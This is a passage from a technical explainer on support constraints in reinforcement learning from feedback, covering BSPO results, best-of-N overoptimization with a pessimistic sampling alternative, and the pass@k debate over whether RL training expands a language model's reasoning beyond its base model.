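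In a second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the human judges. The table shows exactly how often each policy beat the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method that kept improving. It beat unconstrained training and one form of pessimism, but the comparison included no KL-penalised policy, so it doesn't show that a support constraint beats a distribution constraint. In a separate test, DPO won 26% of comparisons against BSPO, and DPO with an imitation term won 30%. Neither DPO method generates new responses during training, so the gap may have little to do with support.

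The threshold needed only rough tuning. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. BSPO still outperformed the other methods when Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the labels, although the corruption made every method perform worse.

The BSPO paper acknowledges that human judgements vary more than a gold model's. It also notes that a prompt unlike those in the comparison data may have no supported response at all. In that case, BSPO gives the policy no useful guidance, whereas a KL penalty would at least keep it near the reference model's answer.

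### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also improve responses without further training by using best-of-N sampling from the base model. This is EMaQ applied to whole responses, so the same limit holds. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, because the chance that at least one of N draws produces response y is at most N · π_base(y).

The same holds for any group of responses. If one base-model response in a million contains a dangerous instruction, at most one in a thousand will contain it when N = 1,000, however high its score. But the protection weakens as N grows. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly half the time, and the reward model gives those answers a score of 1. Nearly all the wrong answers score 0, but one response in 10,000 is a wrong answer that scores 2.

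| N | Correct answer | Overrated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The reward model here is almost perfect by the usual measure, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.02 on the base model's responses. With enough samples, best-of-N still selects the response that the reward model misjudges.

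Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses, R the largest possible reward, and C the average density ratio of the policy we hope to match. If N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall against that policy is at most of the order

R · C · ln(R/e)/N + e · √N.

The first term is the risk that none of the samples is good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second is the effect of the reward model's errors. It follows from the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, because best-of-N keeps the average density ratio at or below N. In the example, this term rises from 0.06 at N = 10 to 2 at N = 10,000.

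Choosing N well does not fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N has a shortfall of the order of e^(2/3) whatever N is, while the best achievable shortfall is of the order of e. For an error e of 0.001, the difference is a factor of ten. It arises because a larger N finds better responses but also loosens the only limit on the policy.

### Pessimism at inference time

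Their alternative separates the two jobs. It aims at the chi-squared-penalised policy described earlier, with the penalty weight α scaled so that

π(y) = π_base(y) · max(0, r(y) − ν)/α,

where r is the learned score and ν again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike in chi-squared preference optimisation, the developer leaves the model unchanged and samples as follows:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and choose ν so that max(0, r(y) − ν)/α averages 1 over the sample.
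2. Draw responses again and accept each one with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − ν).
3. Return the first response accepted. If none of N passes, return one more draw from the base model without any selection.

In the example, α = 0.1 gives ν = 0.80. The sampler always accepts the overrated answer when it appears, accepts a correct answer about one time in six, and never accepts an ordinary wrong answer. It therefore returns a correct answer 99.9% of the time and the overrated one 0.1% of the time. As more samples are drawn, the sampler approaches these rates, whereas best-of-N keeps getting worse.

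Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable α, the shortfall is of the order of e · √C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee. This α depends on e and C, which the developer usually doesn't know. The method needs on the order of R/α samples, apart from a logarithmic factor. Imitating a KL-penalised policy in the same way could take about exp(R/α) samples. With R = 1 and α = 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples instead of a few dozen.

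They tested the sampler on three sets of questions with four reward models. The table shows the percentage by which each method raised the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, using up to 8,192 samples per question.

| Reward model | School maths: best-of-N | Pessimistic | Maths and chemistry exams: best-of-N | Pessimistic | Advanced maths: best-of-N | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
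| OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on school maths, where best-of-N made the model worse. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because Huang and colleagues used the best α for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A developer who could tune α could probably have tuned N as well. They attribute the small differences to each answer being either right or wrong. The best policy then spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to their probabilities under the base model, so its average and largest density ratios are equal. When these ratios are equal, best-of-N with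 a well-chosen N is also close to optimal.

### Checkable answers and pass@k

Keeping a model inside the support protects against a reward that is unreliable elsewhere. A program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code is reliable outside the support too, so the constraint offers little protection and could keep the model from finding new solutions. Researchers disagree about whether training with such programs enables a model to do more than the *base model*, the model before this training, could already do. This training usually has no explicit support constraint, but the model learns only from responses it produces itself.

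The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response solves a problem with probability s, at least one of k independent responses solves it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single response, rises from 25.5% to 50%. But pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model usually solves the second problem at least once in 256 responses.

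Pass@k works like an ε-support for problems, with ε around 1/k. A problem will usually count as solvable if its success rate is far above 1/k and as unsolvable if it is far below. No number of failures can show that the rate is zero. After 8,192 attempts with no success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 in 2,700. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, 8,192 attempts have only a 56% chance of including a success.

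Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce every solution, but only after an astronomically large number of attempts. A claim that training "adds nothing new" is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. It also depends on how the model samples. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%. The model then cannot produce a solution that needs a token outside that set.

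### The case that training reweights existing answers

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on mathematics, code and problems with images, using open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

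Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, where the checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school maths questions, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing does not seem to explain the result, and it can't explain the similar pattern in code, where a program has to pass every test.

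They also found that the base model assigned high per-token probabilities to the trained model's reasoning, and concluded that this reasoning was already within the base model's distribution. This evidence is weaker because it covers 16 responses from each model to only two problems. Per-token averages also hide large differences in the probability of whole responses. If training lowers the average negative log-probability of a 1,000-token solution by 0.1 nats per token, the solution becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

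This training could plausibly make a model lose rare solutions. Yue and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem at each step. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight responses fail 92% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the rare solution less likely. Sampling 32 responses improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to make its answers varied again also helped only a little.

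By contrast, a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger system, beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. The stronger model supplies solutions that the smaller one would hardly ever sample, so the smaller one can learn them without having to find them first.

### Gains and losses counted question by question

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, is the main counter-example. According to Wu and colleagues, it argues that the pattern appears only in areas where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add substantial abilities elsewhere. ProRL uses unusually long training with a KL penalty, but periodically resets the reference model to the current policy, so each reset allows the policy to move further. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, k rounds would be equivalent to one round with a penalty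 k times weaker, as in STR.

Wu and colleagues retested ProRL and several other trained models, recording which questions each model solved at least once. They gave the models in the table 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, except OLMo, which had 256 and was tested only on mathematics questions.

| Trained model | Both models succeed | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
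| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of these changes are due to sampling noise. If each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split as uneven as Phi-4's would occur about 1 time in 3, and one as uneven as OLMo's about 1 time in 7. The splits for ProRL and Skywork are far too uneven to be due to chance. The table therefore supports a net loss for some models and roughly no change for others.

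Training still greatly improves success on the first attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and its base model 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL also stayed ahead on three puzzle tasks, even at the largest number of attempts. These cases support Liu and colleagues' claim that gains are possible, and 39 of version 2's 48 new questions were outside mathematics, as expected from their argument. However, the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%) from a 2024 mathematics competition within 8,192 attempts, while version 1 solved 25 (83.3%).

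ProRL's base model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it started with a wide range of solutions that further training could remove. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Imitation kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on two. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for imitation, but with 256 attempts it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9%.

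### Without a KL penalty, and with a curriculum

Removing the KL penalty does not by itself widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms without the penalty, and all six stayed far below what the base model could reach. On problems similar to the training set, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

In their test, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower. This is one setting in one experiment, and the cause is unclear, but the direction of the divergence explains why the penalty does little to protect rare solutions. If the base model produces a certain kind of solution 1% of the time, a policy that drops it and otherwise copies the base model has a KL(π‖π_base) of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

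These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier with at most 32 billion parameters, and the dispute has continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond its base model. A curriculum could plausibly do this by making rare solutions common enough to learn from. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains a success only 0.08% of the time, so training on that problem alone would make almost no progress. If practice on easier, related problems first raises the success rate to 1%, nearly 8% of groups contain a success, and reinforcement learning can build on a solution that was, for practical purposes, outside the base model's support.
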